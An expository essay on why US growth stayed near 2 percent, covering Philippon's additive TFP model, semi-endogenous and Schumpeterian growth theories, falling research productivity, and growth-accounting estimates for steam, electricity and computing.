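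### Additive growth

All the processes tested so far assume that growth compounds. Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, rejects that assumption for TFP. In *Additive Growth* (2023), he describes US TFP as rising by about 0.025 each year from a 1947 level of 1. That increment amounted to 2.5 percent growth at the start, but only 1.25 percent forty years later, when TFP had doubled.

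Income per person still curves upward under this model, though less steeply than an exponential. Higher TFP makes investment more profitable, so capital per worker rises too. If capital receives a third of income, output per hour is proportional to TFP raised to the power of 1.5.

Income growth provides a rough check on the model. If hours worked per person had not changed, an increment of 0.025 would imply income growth of 2.8 percent a year in 1950–1973, 1.8 percent in 1973–2007 and 1.4 percent in 2007–2025. The actual rates were close, at 2.5, 1.9 and 1.3 percent. But Philippon chose the increment to match TFP over most of the same years, so only the pattern of decline is evidence for the model.

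For his main demonstration, he fits both models to TFP for 1947–1983 and extends them to 2019. The exponential forecast ends up well above actual TFP, while the additive one stays close. He then repeats the exercise from many dates, estimating the trend from recent growth each time. With the slower-moving of his two trend estimates, the typical error after ten years is 4.7 percent of average TFP for the additive model and 6.4 percent for the exponential one. After twenty years, the errors are 6.9 and 11.2 percent.

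Growth could have been exponential and slowed by chance. To test this, Philippon simulates 5,000 histories of exponential growth with the same average and volatility as the American data. The additive model forecasts better in a quarter of them, but its advantage is as large as in the actual data in only 2 percent. Among the simulated histories in which growth slows, that share is 4 percent.

This is good evidence against an exponential with a constant underlying rate. It's weaker evidence against an exponential whose rate fell once or twice, because that would also make old growth rates a poor guide to later ones.

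### Replies to the additive model

The LessWrong post *report likelihood ratios* responds to the 2022 edition of Philippon's paper by comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to US data since 1954. In the first comparison, the additive model's probability is about 50 times higher. But yearly swings in TFP growth have shrunk since 1954, and the additive model captures this automatically, because a shock of constant size is a smaller percentage of a higher level. When both models allow volatility to decline, the ratio falls to 1.56. Someone who initially considered the two models equally likely should then give the additive model a probability of only 61 percent.

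The post also examines British data going back to the Middle Ages. When both models are allowed to change their trend and volatility at the three dates Philippon proposes, the data favor the exponential model by a factor of 3,742. The post warns against taking this number literally, since its search for the best fit may have failed.

*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compares the exponential and additive models more thoroughly. This Jones is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not the Charles Jones who ran the 1995 tests. The paper starts with a 90 percent probability on the exponential model and updates it according to how well each model forecasts US TFP ten years ahead. Data up to 1960 are inconclusive, partly because the jump in productivity during the 1930s looks like compounding. The probability of the additive model rises from the 1970s onward and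 ends near 100 percent. This result holds if volatility can change at three dates, or if the trend in both models can change twice.

The difference from the post's result comes largely from the forecast horizon. Over one year, a line and an exponential with the same starting growth rate are practically identical. Philippon's 2023 comparison also finds near certainty for the additive model at every horizon tested except one year. Over ten years, an exponential forecast based on past growth rates is repeatedly too high when growth is falling.

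Ten-year forecasts made in successive years share nine years, though, so one surprising year affects many scores. Jones and colleagues add these scores together and reduce their influence by three-quarters, partly to avoid false precision. The near certainty is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The improvement in accuracy is easier to interpret, with the additive model's typical ten-year error about a third smaller.

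The paper finds a similar advantage for the additive model in 22 of 23 countries. Its text names Ireland as the exception, but its list of forecast errors shows Greece. Professional forecasters' ten-year productivity forecasts also resemble the additive model. These forecasts are weaker support, because a forecaster who believes in exponential growth but keeps lowering the expected rate would produce almost the same numbers. At 1.2 percent growth, the additive and exponential models differ by less than one percentage point after ten years.

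Jones and colleagues describe a straight line as a useful approximation of TFP's path, not an exact fit, and accept that they could not reject a gentler upward curve. They are also more restrained in the abstract of the paper's National Bureau of Economic Research edition, where they call US growth "conditionally additive".

Philippon also supports additive growth with a thought experiment in which the productivity surge of the 1930s, which he attributes to electricity, comes twenty years earlier. Under exponential growth, output per hour today would be twice as high, which he finds wildly implausible. Under additive growth, GDP would be about 15 percent higher. But the doubling assumes that twenty extra years of fast growth would have come on top of everything that followed. Earlier electrification might instead have used up the same opportunities sooner, which is compatible with an exponential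 trend.

### A century of compounding or adding

The two models give similar forecasts over ten years but very different ones over a century. Philippon estimates TFP growth at 1.2 percent a year in the exponential model, and a yearly increment of 0.027 from a level of 3 in the additive model. He uses these estimates to forecast GDP from 2020 to 2060 with population held constant. The table extends his calculation to 2120, with ranges that cover two standard errors in the estimated trend.

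| Model | Income per person in 2060 (2020 = 1) | Income per person in 2120 (2020 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2.0 (1.6 to 2.6) | 6.0 (3.3 to 10.8) |
| Additive | 1.6 (1.4 to 1.8) | 2.6 (2.1 to 3.1) |

By 2120 the central exponential forecast is more than twice the additive one, and the ranges no longer overlap. Income growth in the additive model falls from about 1.35 percent a year in 2020 to 0.7 percent in 2120. The growth rate then keeps falling towards zero, although income rises without limit.

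The additive range is too narrow for a forecast of that length, because the increment has not stayed constant for longer than about two centuries. A formal test finds a break in US TFP in 1933, the same year Jones's test placed its largest shift in income growth. Philippon finds two earlier breaks, around 1650 and 1830, using British income per person as a rough guide to productivity. The increment roughly quadrupled around 1830 and rose about ninefold around 1930.

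Philippon therefore suggests a model in which growth is additive within an era, but each year has a small chance of starting a new era. The new era's increment is proportional to the level of TFP already reached, so growth compounds from one era to the next. He puts the chance of a new era at no more than 1 percent a year. At 1 percent, the probability of at least one new era within a century is 63 percent.

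If a new era began in 2070 with the same proportional increment as the one that began in 1830, the forecast for 2120 would rise from 2.6 to about 3.1 times income in 2020. A new era on the scale of the one in the 1930s would raise it to about 10 times, well above the central exponential forecast.

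## Why growth stayed steady while its causes changed

Most of the factors that economists think cause growth increased greatly in the twentieth century, but growth did not speed up to match. American adults over 25 had an average of 9.3 years of schooling in 1950 and 12.6 years in 1986. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) in 1950, and almost a million by the late 1980s. Investment in machinery and vehicles rose from 4.4 to 7.2 percent of GDP over the same decades, and rich countries opened up to trade. Yet income per person grew more slowly after 1973 than in the post-war decades before.

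A forecaster needs to know why growth stayed steady. If growth does not depend on these factors, the trend may continue whatever happens to them. But if growth stayed at 2 percent only because they kept rising, it should slow once they stop rising.

### The 1995 test

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, economists developed endogenous growth models, which explain growth by choices made within the economy, such as how much to invest or how many people to employ in research. In many of these models, a permanent increase in investment or research raises the growth rate permanently. Jones pointed out in his 1995 paper that this prediction is easy to check. If investment or research has permanently risen by a lot, growth should have risen too, unless something else offset the effect.

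He applied the test to two groups of models. In the simpler group, output is proportional to capital, broadly defined, so an extra machine always adds as much to output as the last one did. Growth is then

growth rate = B × i − δ

Here B is output per unit of capital, i is the share of output invested, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. US capital is worth about three years' output, so B is about one third. Raising the investment share by three percentage points should therefore raise growth permanently by one point. Japan's growth fell between the early 1950s and the late 1980s, even though its investment rose from 16 to 30 percent of GDP. At that value of B, the increase in investment should have raised growth by more than four points.

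The American record alone is much weaker evidence. US investment rose only from 16.5 to 18.1 percent of GDP, and growth is too volatile for anyone to detect the extra half point this implies. Jones got better evidence by using data for rich countries since 1950 to estimate what happens after the investment share rises permanently by one point. Growth rises for about six years, then returns to its old rate, leaving output about 1.1 percent higher. Since good years also encourage firms to invest, he repeated the estimate under a range of assumptions about the immediate effect of investment, and the boost still lasted less than eight years.

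The other group of models makes growth proportional to the number of researchers. A fivefold increase in researchers should have raised productivity growth fivefold, say from 1.5 to 7.5 percent a year. But productivity growth had no distinct trend in the United States or Germany, and it fell in France and Japan. Treating the four countries as one economy with shared ideas doesn't explain the discrepancy, because research grew rapidly in all of them. Imprecise estimates of growth can't explain it either, because the gap is far too large.

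### Growth from outside the model

An older theory passes the test. In the model that Robert Solow published in 1956, output Y depends on capital K, labour L and the level of technology A:

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

The exponent α is about one third, so each additional machine adds less to output than the one before. An economy that invests more builds up capital until the extra investment only replaces what wears out. If the investment share rises from 20 to 25 percent, income per person eventually ends up about 12 percent higher. It then grows at the same rate as before, the growth rate of A.

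Jones's estimates fit this pattern, although the 1.1 percent gain in output is somewhat smaller than the 1.3 to 2 percent he calculates from Solow's model. The model also fits the fact that the ratio of capital to output has been stable. According to Jones's 2016 survey, changes in that ratio added only 0.1 percentage points to the 2.5 percent annual growth in American output per hour between 1948 and 2013.

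Solow assumed that technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside his model. Someone who uses the model to forecast 2 percent growth has therefore put the 2 percent in at the start. Jones thinks that treating technical progress as wholly external goes too far, since more people looking for ideas will surely find more of them.

### When ideas get harder to find

Jones's own answer, semi-endogenous growth, keeps research as the source of growth but lets ideas become harder to find. The stock of ideas grows according to

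dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive it makes workers, and dA/dt is the amount added each year. R is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ, which is usually between 0 and 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If λ is lower, they produce less than twice as many because some of them make the same discoveries. The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and negative if researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

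Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, g:

g = θ × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the top grows at λn and the bottom at (1−φ)g. Setting these equal gives

g = λn / (1−φ)

Long-run growth therefore depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, while the number itself affects only the level of income. This result requires φ to be below 1. If φ is exactly 1, A drops out of the growth equation, leaving the model that failed Jones's test.

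*The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) estimates that between 1950 and 2007 the stock of ideas, A, grew 1.61 percent a year and the number of researchers in advanced countries grew 4.2 percent a year. If λ is 1, then 1−φ is 4.2 divided by 1.61, or 2.6, and φ is −1.6. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, the same percentage improvement takes about six times as many researchers (2 to the power 2.6). At 1.61 percent a year, the stock of ideas doubles every 43 years. The number of researchers also rises about sixfold in that time, so growth in A stays at 1.61 percent.

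Suppose a government doubles the number of researchers overnight, and the number then keeps growing at 4.2 percent a year. Growth in ideas jumps to 3.2 percent, falls below 2 percent within 25 years and eventually returns to 1.61 percent. The stock of ideas ends up 30 percent larger than it would have been. The extra research makes people richer without permanently changing the growth rate, which is the pattern to be explained.

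The arithmetic shows that the theory is consistent with the facts, but the close fit is not evidence for the theory, because Fernald and Jones chose the ratio of g to n to match data from the period. Directly measuring whether ideas have become harder to find would give better evidence.

### Falling research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tried to do this for individual products, firms and industries. They define research productivity as a growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers who produce it.

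Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Chip density kept growing at about 35 percent a year, but by 2014 maintaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8 percent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). In medicine, where they measured output by years of life saved, productivity fell by a factor of between 1.2 and 25.3 for heart disease and various cancers. They calculate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate.

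In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object that these results depend on what counts as an idea. Research productivity fell 18-fold if every idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if every idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Bloom and colleagues call their definition a convenience and write that a more accurate title might have been "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?"

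That is the right question to ask about the two percent trend, so the objection matters little for chips. It matters more in medicine, where Bloom and colleagues switched to counting years of life because life expectancy tends to rise in a straight line. As Guzey and colleagues argue, choosing the unit to fit the historical path makes the output of ideas look roughly constant by construction. Any increase in the number of researchers must then appear as a fall in their productivity.

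Guzey and colleagues also argue that progress in a single product is weak evidence of progress in general. Any one technology eventually runs into diminishing returns, but growth can continue if new technologies replace it. Bloom and colleagues recognise this, so they also examine productivity for the whole economy, where the definition of an idea matters much less. Annual growth in US total factor productivity has not risen since 1950 in percentage terms or, in Philippon's additive model, in absolute terms. The number of researchers has multiplied, so each one has contributed less on both measures.

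The size of the decline in research productivity is uncertain because official statistics miss a lot of research. Jones notes that about 70 percent of measured R&D takes place in manufacturing, and Walmart and Goldman Sachs report doing none. If formal laboratories partly replaced tinkering that firms never recorded, true research effort grew more slowly than the official count, and research productivity fell by less than measured.

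The number of patents relative to the amount of research also fell for most of the century. American inventors received about as many patents in 1985 as in 1915 or 1950, even though research had grown. The number then rose sharply, partly because the law began to allow patents on software and business methods, but economic growth did not rise to match. Patent counts are therefore a poor guide to the output of ideas, at least in recent decades.

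### The Schumpeterian reply

Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, offer another explanation of why more researchers did not bring faster growth. A larger economy has more products, and research on any one of them does little for the rest. Five times as many researchers working on five times as many products improve each product no faster than before. Theories of this kind are called Schumpeterian, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. In the version that Ha and Howitt use for their forecasts,

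g = c × s^σ

where s is the share of GDP spent on research, c is a constant, and σ measures how strongly growth responds to that share. A constant share produces constant growth, even if the population stops growing.

The American data for the second half of the century support this fairly well. R&D spending stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent of GDP from 1957 to 2000, and productivity growth had no overall trend, while the growth rate of the number of researchers fell by more than two-thirds. Under semi-endogenous theory, that fall should eventually have slowed productivity growth too. Productivity growth did decline until about 1975, but then rose.

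Ha and Howitt also fitted both theories to data ending in 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995, then used each to forecast productivity up to 2000, with the actual research figures for the later years as inputs. The semi-endogenous forecasts had almost twice the average error of the others because they kept predicting a slowdown that did not happen.

The data end at a point that favors the Schumpeterian theory, because growth in income per person slowed after 2001 and again after 2007. This does not prove that slower growth in research caused the slowdown, but predicting one now looks like a less serious mistake.

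The research share is also less constant than it appears. Without military and space research, R&D rose steadily as a share of GDP, which is hard to explain with Schumpeterian theory. The semi-endogenous forecasts still did worse with these figures, however. Jones's 2016 survey shows a much larger increase over a longer period, with investment in R&D, software and entertainment rising from less than 1 percent of GDP in 1929 to nearly 5 percent in recent years. If growth depended on that share, growth should have risen substantially.

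Jones also objects that Schumpeterian theory requires φ to be exactly 1 and the number of products to grow exactly in proportion to the population. If both fall short even slightly, long-run growth again depends on population growth. Ha and Howitt reply with estimates of a more general model. These do not fit the semi-endogenous version either, though many are imprecise.

When Ha and Howitt fitted the theories to productivity data from 1953 to 2000, the semi-endogenous model had a typical error of 4.35, the Schumpeterian model 4.49, and a plain exponential trend 4.67. These errors are so similar that they give little basis for choosing between the two theories, or for preferring either to the plain trend. But if the Schumpeterian theory favored by Ha and Howitt is right, rich countries can keep growing at the old rate by spending the same share of output on research, whereas if Jones's semi-endogenous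 theory is right, they also need the number of researchers to keep growing as fast as before.

### Growth from increases that cannot last

Fernald and Jones used the semi-endogenous model to divide up the growth in American output per hour between 1950 and 2007, which averaged about 2 percent a year.

| Source of growth | Contribution (points a year) | Share of total (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Better-educated and more experienced workers | 0.4 | 20 |
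| Rising share of workers in research | 1.2 | 58 |
| Growing population | 0.4 | 21 |

Capital relative to output contributed almost nothing. The number of researchers grew 4.2 percent a year, with about 3.1 points from the rising share of workers in research and 1.1 points from population growth. Multiplying each part by 0.38, the ratio of idea growth to researcher growth, gives the last two rows of the table.

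About four fifths of growth therefore came from increases that must end at some point. Americans born in 1880 had just over seven years of schooling, and those born in 1950 had about thirteen. Schooling rose more slowly for later generations and has levelled off for the most recent. The average for the whole workforce will keep rising only until the older, less educated workers have retired. The share of workers in research cannot rise forever because it cannot exceed 100 percent.

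Jones's 2016 survey describes another source of growth, which this accounting does not separate out. In 1960, 94 percent of American doctors and lawyers were white men, compared with 62 percent in 2008. By one estimate he cites, better use of the talents of women and Black Americans accounted for 15 to 20 percent of growth in output per worker over that period. This source of growth is temporary because the barriers that held these groups back can be removed only once.

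On this account, the 2 percent figure is partly a coincidence. Schooling, research and population changed for largely separate reasons, and nothing in the theory makes their contributions add up to 2 percent, or to the same total in every period. Growth was not perfectly constant, so the coincidence is smaller than it may seem. Still, Fernald and Jones conclude that a century and a half of roughly constant growth does not show that the economy is on a path it can maintain.

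If population growth were the only source of growth to continue at its old rate, income per person would eventually grow about 0.4 percent a year. Income would then rise by half in a century instead of sevenfold. But the decline would be gradual, because growth in the equation depends on the stock of ideas and the number of researchers, and neither changes suddenly. The next table shows growth in ideas, calculated from Fernald and Jones's figures with a starting rate of 1.61 percent and excluding gains from schooling.

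| Annual growth in researchers | Idea growth after 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Ideas after 100 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 percent | 1.61 percent | 1.61 percent | 1.61 percent | 5.0 |
| 1 percent | 0.94 percent | 0.71 percent | 0.53 percent | 2.2 |
| Zero | 0.79 percent | 0.52 percent | 0.31 percent | 1.9 |

In the zero row, the population and the share of researchers are constant. Growth falls by half within about 25 years but is still above 0.3 percent after a century. So the theory predicts a marked but gradual slowdown as population growth falls.

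The timing of the slowdown is much less certain. By official counts, researchers make up less than half a percent of the population in the rich countries, so their share could keep rising for a long time. A share of 0.4 percent growing at 3.1 percent a year would reach only about 9 percent after a century. China and India have more than a third of the world's people and until recently contributed very little to research at the frontier. China awarded almost no doctorates in science and engineering in 1978, but by 2010 it awarded 25 percent more than the United States. Women are only 12 percent of American inventors, according to Axios' *How economic growth can endure as population growth slows*. Fernald and Jones also mention that machines might replace some human labour, including in research, and raise growth.

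*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) weighs the same forces and concludes that American growth has been well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years and could slow markedly. This forecast depends on the theory used to account for past growth. Fernald and Jones infer research's contribution by assigning to it whatever growth capital and workers' skills do not explain, then dividing that remainder according to the semi-endogenous formula. In Ha and Howitt's theory, much of the same productivity growth could continue indefinitely. The evidence on schooling is firmer, because the rise in schooling has visibly slowed and both theories allow schooling to raise income.

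### Many inventions, one smooth total

A simpler explanation is that steady growth averages over thousands of inventions. Nintil compares a technology to a mine. Returns rise as people learn to exploit it, then fall as the best material runs out, but somebody opens another mine. In the United States, for example, oil output from conventional fields declined much as forecasters had predicted, but shale drilling then added a new source. If many technologies rise and fade at unrelated times, their combined effect can be smooth even though none of them grows steadily.

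Growth is steadier when it comes from many small inventions than when it comes from a few large ones. Suppose ten inventions arrive in an average year, at random times, and each raises productivity by 0.2 percent. Growth then averages 2 percent a year, and the average over a decade typically varies by about 0.2 percentage points. If the same growth came from four inventions per decade, each worth 5 percent, the ten-year average would typically vary by one percentage point.

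Actual growth varied more than the example with small inventions allows. In that example, average growth over two successive periods of 22 or 23 years should differ by about 0.2 percentage points, but the fall between 1950–1973 and 1973–1995 was more than three times as large. Inventions must therefore vary in size or come in clusters, unless something other than invention caused the fall. Nintil also concludes that the pattern of inventions is somewhere between random and clustered, because productivity growth has been only roughly constant.

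Averaging can explain why growth is smooth, but it can't explain why the rate is 2 percent or why it didn't rise as research expanded. If the difficulty and value of inventions had stayed the same, five times as many researchers should have produced five times as many inventions each year, and growth should have been five times as fast. Averaging therefore has to be combined with one of the other theories. It also smooths growth only if inventions are largely independent, which is doubtful for a general-purpose technology such as electricity, whose spread changed many industries at once.

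## Why electricity and computing left no visible break in growth

The effects of small, unrelated inventions can average out, but steam, electricity and computing were much larger inventions. They are general-purpose technologies, meaning that most of the economy comes to use them, they keep improving and they lead to further inventions. If any invention could change the trend in income per person, one of these should have.

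Economists estimate a technology's contribution by growth accounting. Firms install more of the new equipment, and its makers learn to produce it more cheaply, so the contribution to growth is

(share of the equipment in income × growth in its quantity) + (share of its makers in output × their productivity growth)

The formula uses the income share because, in a competitive market, what equipment earns reflects what it adds to output. A new technology may also raise productivity elsewhere, for instance by allowing a better factory layout, but these spillovers are much harder to measure.

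Crafts applied this method to steam in Britain in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003) and to electricity in the United States in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001). The table gives his results and comparable figures for information technology (IT), which here covers computers, software and communication equipment. Only the electricity figures include spillovers.

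| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| Steam, Britain | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| Steam, Britain | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| Electricity, US | 1919–1929 | 0.98 |
| IT, US | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| IT, US | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
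| IT, US | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam did not catch up with water as a source of power in Britain until around 1830. Engines then made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital. Watt's design worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, and a horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire mill as much in 1830 as in 1800. High-pressure engines became profitable in textile mills only after boilers improved in the 1840s. By 1870 the yearly cost of a horsepower had fallen from about £20 to £8, yet mining and cotton still used almost half of all steam power. Railways account for about two thirds of steam's contribution to growth at its peak.

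British growth did speed up during this period. Crafts's 2001 figures imply that income per person grew about 0.2 percent a year in 1760–1800, 0.5 percent in 1800–1830 and 1.1 percent in 1830–1860. Steam accounts for roughly 0.25 percentage points of the last increase. In *The sources of British economic growth since the industrial revolution*, Crafts (2023) also finds that productivity growth peaked in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, when steam contributed most. The timing therefore roughly fits steam, although steam explains only part of the acceleration. The claim that great inventions left no break in growth fits the United States after 1870 much better.

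### Electricity

American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) puts electric motors' share of factories' mechanical drive at under 5 percent in 1899. That share reached half about two decades later and 78 percent by 1929.

The layout of existing factories explains much of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts under the ceiling of every floor, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. The whole network turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop an entire room. At first, owners who switched to electricity just replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but left the work organised as before.

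The large gains from electricity came from giving each machine its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work, and managers could alter one department without stopping the others. But few owners would scrap a working factory to get these benefits. Many waited until the 1920s, when electricity from regional utilities had become cheap and firms were building new plants.

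David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, show that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, after three decades of growth below 1 percent a year. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups. Devine's figures imply that factories produced 64 percent more in 1929 than in 1919 with 8 percent more capital and 5 percent fewer hours of work.

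The end of mass immigration from Europe, which made labour scarce and expensive, and the spread of Henry Ford's assembly-line methods also contributed to productivity growth in the 1920s. Crafts relies on an estimate by David and Wright, who compared industries and attributed 2.4 points of manufacturing's annual TFP growth to individual motors. Since manufacturing was about 30 percent of the economy, that adds 0.7 points to total growth. Without this spillover, electricity's contribution in the 1920s would be about 0.3 points.

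The surge in manufacturing barely shows in national income. Crafts's figures imply that US income per person grew 2.0 percent a year over 1899–1929 and 2.1 percent in the 1920s. Most of the economy was outside manufacturing, and farming, for example, raised its TFP by only 14 percent over the decade, compared with 76 percent in manufacturing. The new factories also needed less capital for their output. Manufacturers had increased their capital by 71 percent in the previous decade, so in the 1920s better methods partly replaced additional machines as a source of growth.

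### Computing

Engineers built the first electronic computers in the 1940s and the first microprocessors in the early 1970s. David and Wright cite an estimate that in 1979 computers provided only 0.56 percent of the services that American businesses got from their durable equipment. By the late 1980s, computers had spread through the economy about as far as electricity had spread through manufacturing at the start of the twentieth century.

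In 1987 Robert Solow joked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow productivity paradox. David answered by comparing the computer with the electric dynamo, which had also taken decades to raise productivity. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, Oliner and Sichel (2000) recall that their earlier work had found no paradox. Computers were still a small fraction of all capital, so expectations had been unrealistic. They estimate that the use of IT and the production of computers accounted for about two thirds of a one-percentage-point rise in annual productivity growth in the second half of the 1990s.

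The table suggests that IT was already raising measured productivity growth when Solow made his joke. Output per hour grew 1.36 percent a year in 1974–1990, and IT contributed half of that. Everything else contributed only 0.68 points, so the weakness lay mostly outside computing. US statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which no one has done for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimates that this adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points to IT's contribution. Without it, IT's contribution before 1995 would be far larger than steam's but about equal to electricity's.

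Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) find that IT still contributed significantly to productivity growth after 2004, but less than it had between 1995 and 2004. *Will history repeat itself?*, a comment on their work, points out that productivity growth also slowed partway through electrification and then accelerated. David and Wright had already warned against using such parallels to predict the path of computing, since that path depends on future business and policy decisions.

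### Small shares and falling prices

Conversable Economist quotes Charles Jones as saying that a desk computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, an increase of between 26 and 27 doublings. The impact of even such a large improvement on national income depends on how much of the economy it affects.

If computing's share of income stays constant at s, growth accounting implies that output is proportional to

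(quantity of computing)^s

Computer hardware accounted for about 1 percent of income in 1974–1990 and almost 2 percent in the late 1990s. A 100-million-fold increase in computing power per machine raises output by 20 percent if hardware's share is 1 percent, and by 45 percent if it is 2 percent. Over half a century, that adds 0.4 or 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. Total computing power grew even more because the number of machines also rose, but another hundredfold increase would add only 5 to 10 percent to output.

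Equipment adds much more to growth when it accounts for a larger share of income, even if its use grows no faster. Steam horsepower per British worker grew about 4 percent a year in both 1760–1800 and 1870–1910. In the first period, stationary steam engines accounted for 0.1 percent of income, so their growing use added 0.004 percentage points to annual growth. In the second, they accounted for 2.2 percent and added 0.09 points. The savings from cheaper steam power were modest even when steam was widely used. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of a horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices, and by 1910 Britain used 9.7 million horsepower. The saving came to 1.8 percent of GDP, or about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

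Falling prices help keep computing's share of total spending small. If the price of computing halves and people buy twice as much, that share does not change. If they buy only 1.4 times as much, the share falls by 30 percent, and each further improvement then adds less to growth than the one before. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below one, an input that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of spending.

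In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones's chart of the IT share of value added from 1985 to 2025 fits on an axis from 3 to 4.5 percent, and he comments that rapid price declines dominate. But the share of IT equipment in business income rose from 3.3 percent in 1974–1990 to 6.3 percent in 1996–2001. Falling prices slowed that rise but did not prevent it.

Rapid price declines also make a computer expensive to own. Oliner and Sichel estimate that a personal computer in 1997 had to earn 68 cents a year for every dollar of its value. All 68 cents count towards GDP, but 30 covered depreciation, 34 covered the fall in computer prices, and only 4 were the owner's net return.

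### New sources of growth for old ones

Jones also suggests that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing. Suppose that each major technology adds one percentage point to annual growth for forty years and then nothing, and that a new one arrives every twenty years. Two are then always active, so growth is always 2 percent. No break appears when a technology arrives, because an older one stops contributing at the same moment. But if one had never been invented, growth would have been 1 percent for forty years, and income would have ended about a third lower.

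Without the new technology, growth in this example would be slower than 2 percent. The past average of 2 percent already includes the gains from electricity, engines and computers, so a forecaster who adds the effect of a new technology to a 2 percent baseline assumes that the older sources will keep contributing as much as before.

*Some Thoughts on the Possibility of Changes in Trend Growth* (Jones 2000) gives a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. In almost all models where growth comes from ideas, even an extremely productive idea raises growth only temporarily, much as a one-off increase in research does. To raise growth permanently, an invention would have to make all later ideas easier to find. Jones therefore suggested that IT might be just the next in a series of revolutions that hold US growth above its long-run rate.

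The evidence for replacement is mixed. Crafts's figures imply that electricity's contribution rose from about 0.35 points in 1899–1919 to 0.98 in the 1920s, while the contribution of everything else fell from about 1.6 to 1.1. That fits the explanation well, although a single decade may be unusual. Computing fits less well, because when IT's contribution rose by 0.9 points in the late 1990s, the contribution of everything else stayed at about 0.65 and total growth rose. Growth from other sources had weakened much earlier, after 1973, and computing made up for part of that loss.

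Economists once blamed a similar gap for slower growth in late Victorian Britain, arguing that the gains from steam ran out before electricity was ready. Crafts doubts this, because he estimates that steam's contribution fell by only 0.17 points after 1870, and steam power was still spreading through industry.

Growth accounting can't show exactly how fast the economy would have grown without a technology, because firms would have bought something else instead. Removing IT's entire contribution from 1974–2001 reduces the rise in output per hour from 57 percent to 21 percent, which almost certainly overstates the loss. If other equipment would have served businesses just as well, only the productivity gains in making IT would be lost, and growth in 1974–1990 would have been 1.1 percent a year. Actual growth was 1.36 percent a year, and removing IT's entire contribution lowers it to 0.68 percent.

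### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offer another reason why the effects of a new technology may be hard to see at first. To use it well, firms have to redesign jobs, retrain staff and write new procedures. This work is an investment, since it takes time now and brings benefits later, but official statistics mostly do not count it as output.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce goods worth 100. It assigns ten of them to reorganise production, and its output of goods falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10 percent, even though the firm has produced a better way of working. The ten then return to their old jobs, and the new methods raise everyone's output to 15 percent above its original level. Total output is now 115, so measured productivity jumps by 28 percent with no recorded investment to explain it. On a chart, productivity dips and then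 climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

Economy-wide, this unmeasured investment distorts measured growth only while its share of output is changing or its returns are arriving. If it rose from 1 to 3 percent of output over ten years, measured growth would be about 0.2 percentage points a year too low. The J-curve can therefore delay a visible acceleration, but it can't by itself explain why none appeared over half a century. The later gains should show up as unusually fast growth. These gains could remain hidden if firms were by then making large unmeasured investments in the next technology.

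Some of the early dip in productivity may be a real loss and not a measurement error. The Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), cites evidence that manufacturers' productivity follows a J-shape after they adopt new technology, because adjustment costs cause losses before the larger gains arrive. Firms that expect quick results may give up before then.

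### How large an effect would have to be

Jones compared US growth in 1880–1929 with growth in 1950–1987. Growth varied so much that only a change of more than about 1.75 percentage points a year would have been statistically significant. Crafts estimates that electricity added just 0.56 points a year over 1899–1929, and IT's contribution exceeded 1.75 points only briefly.

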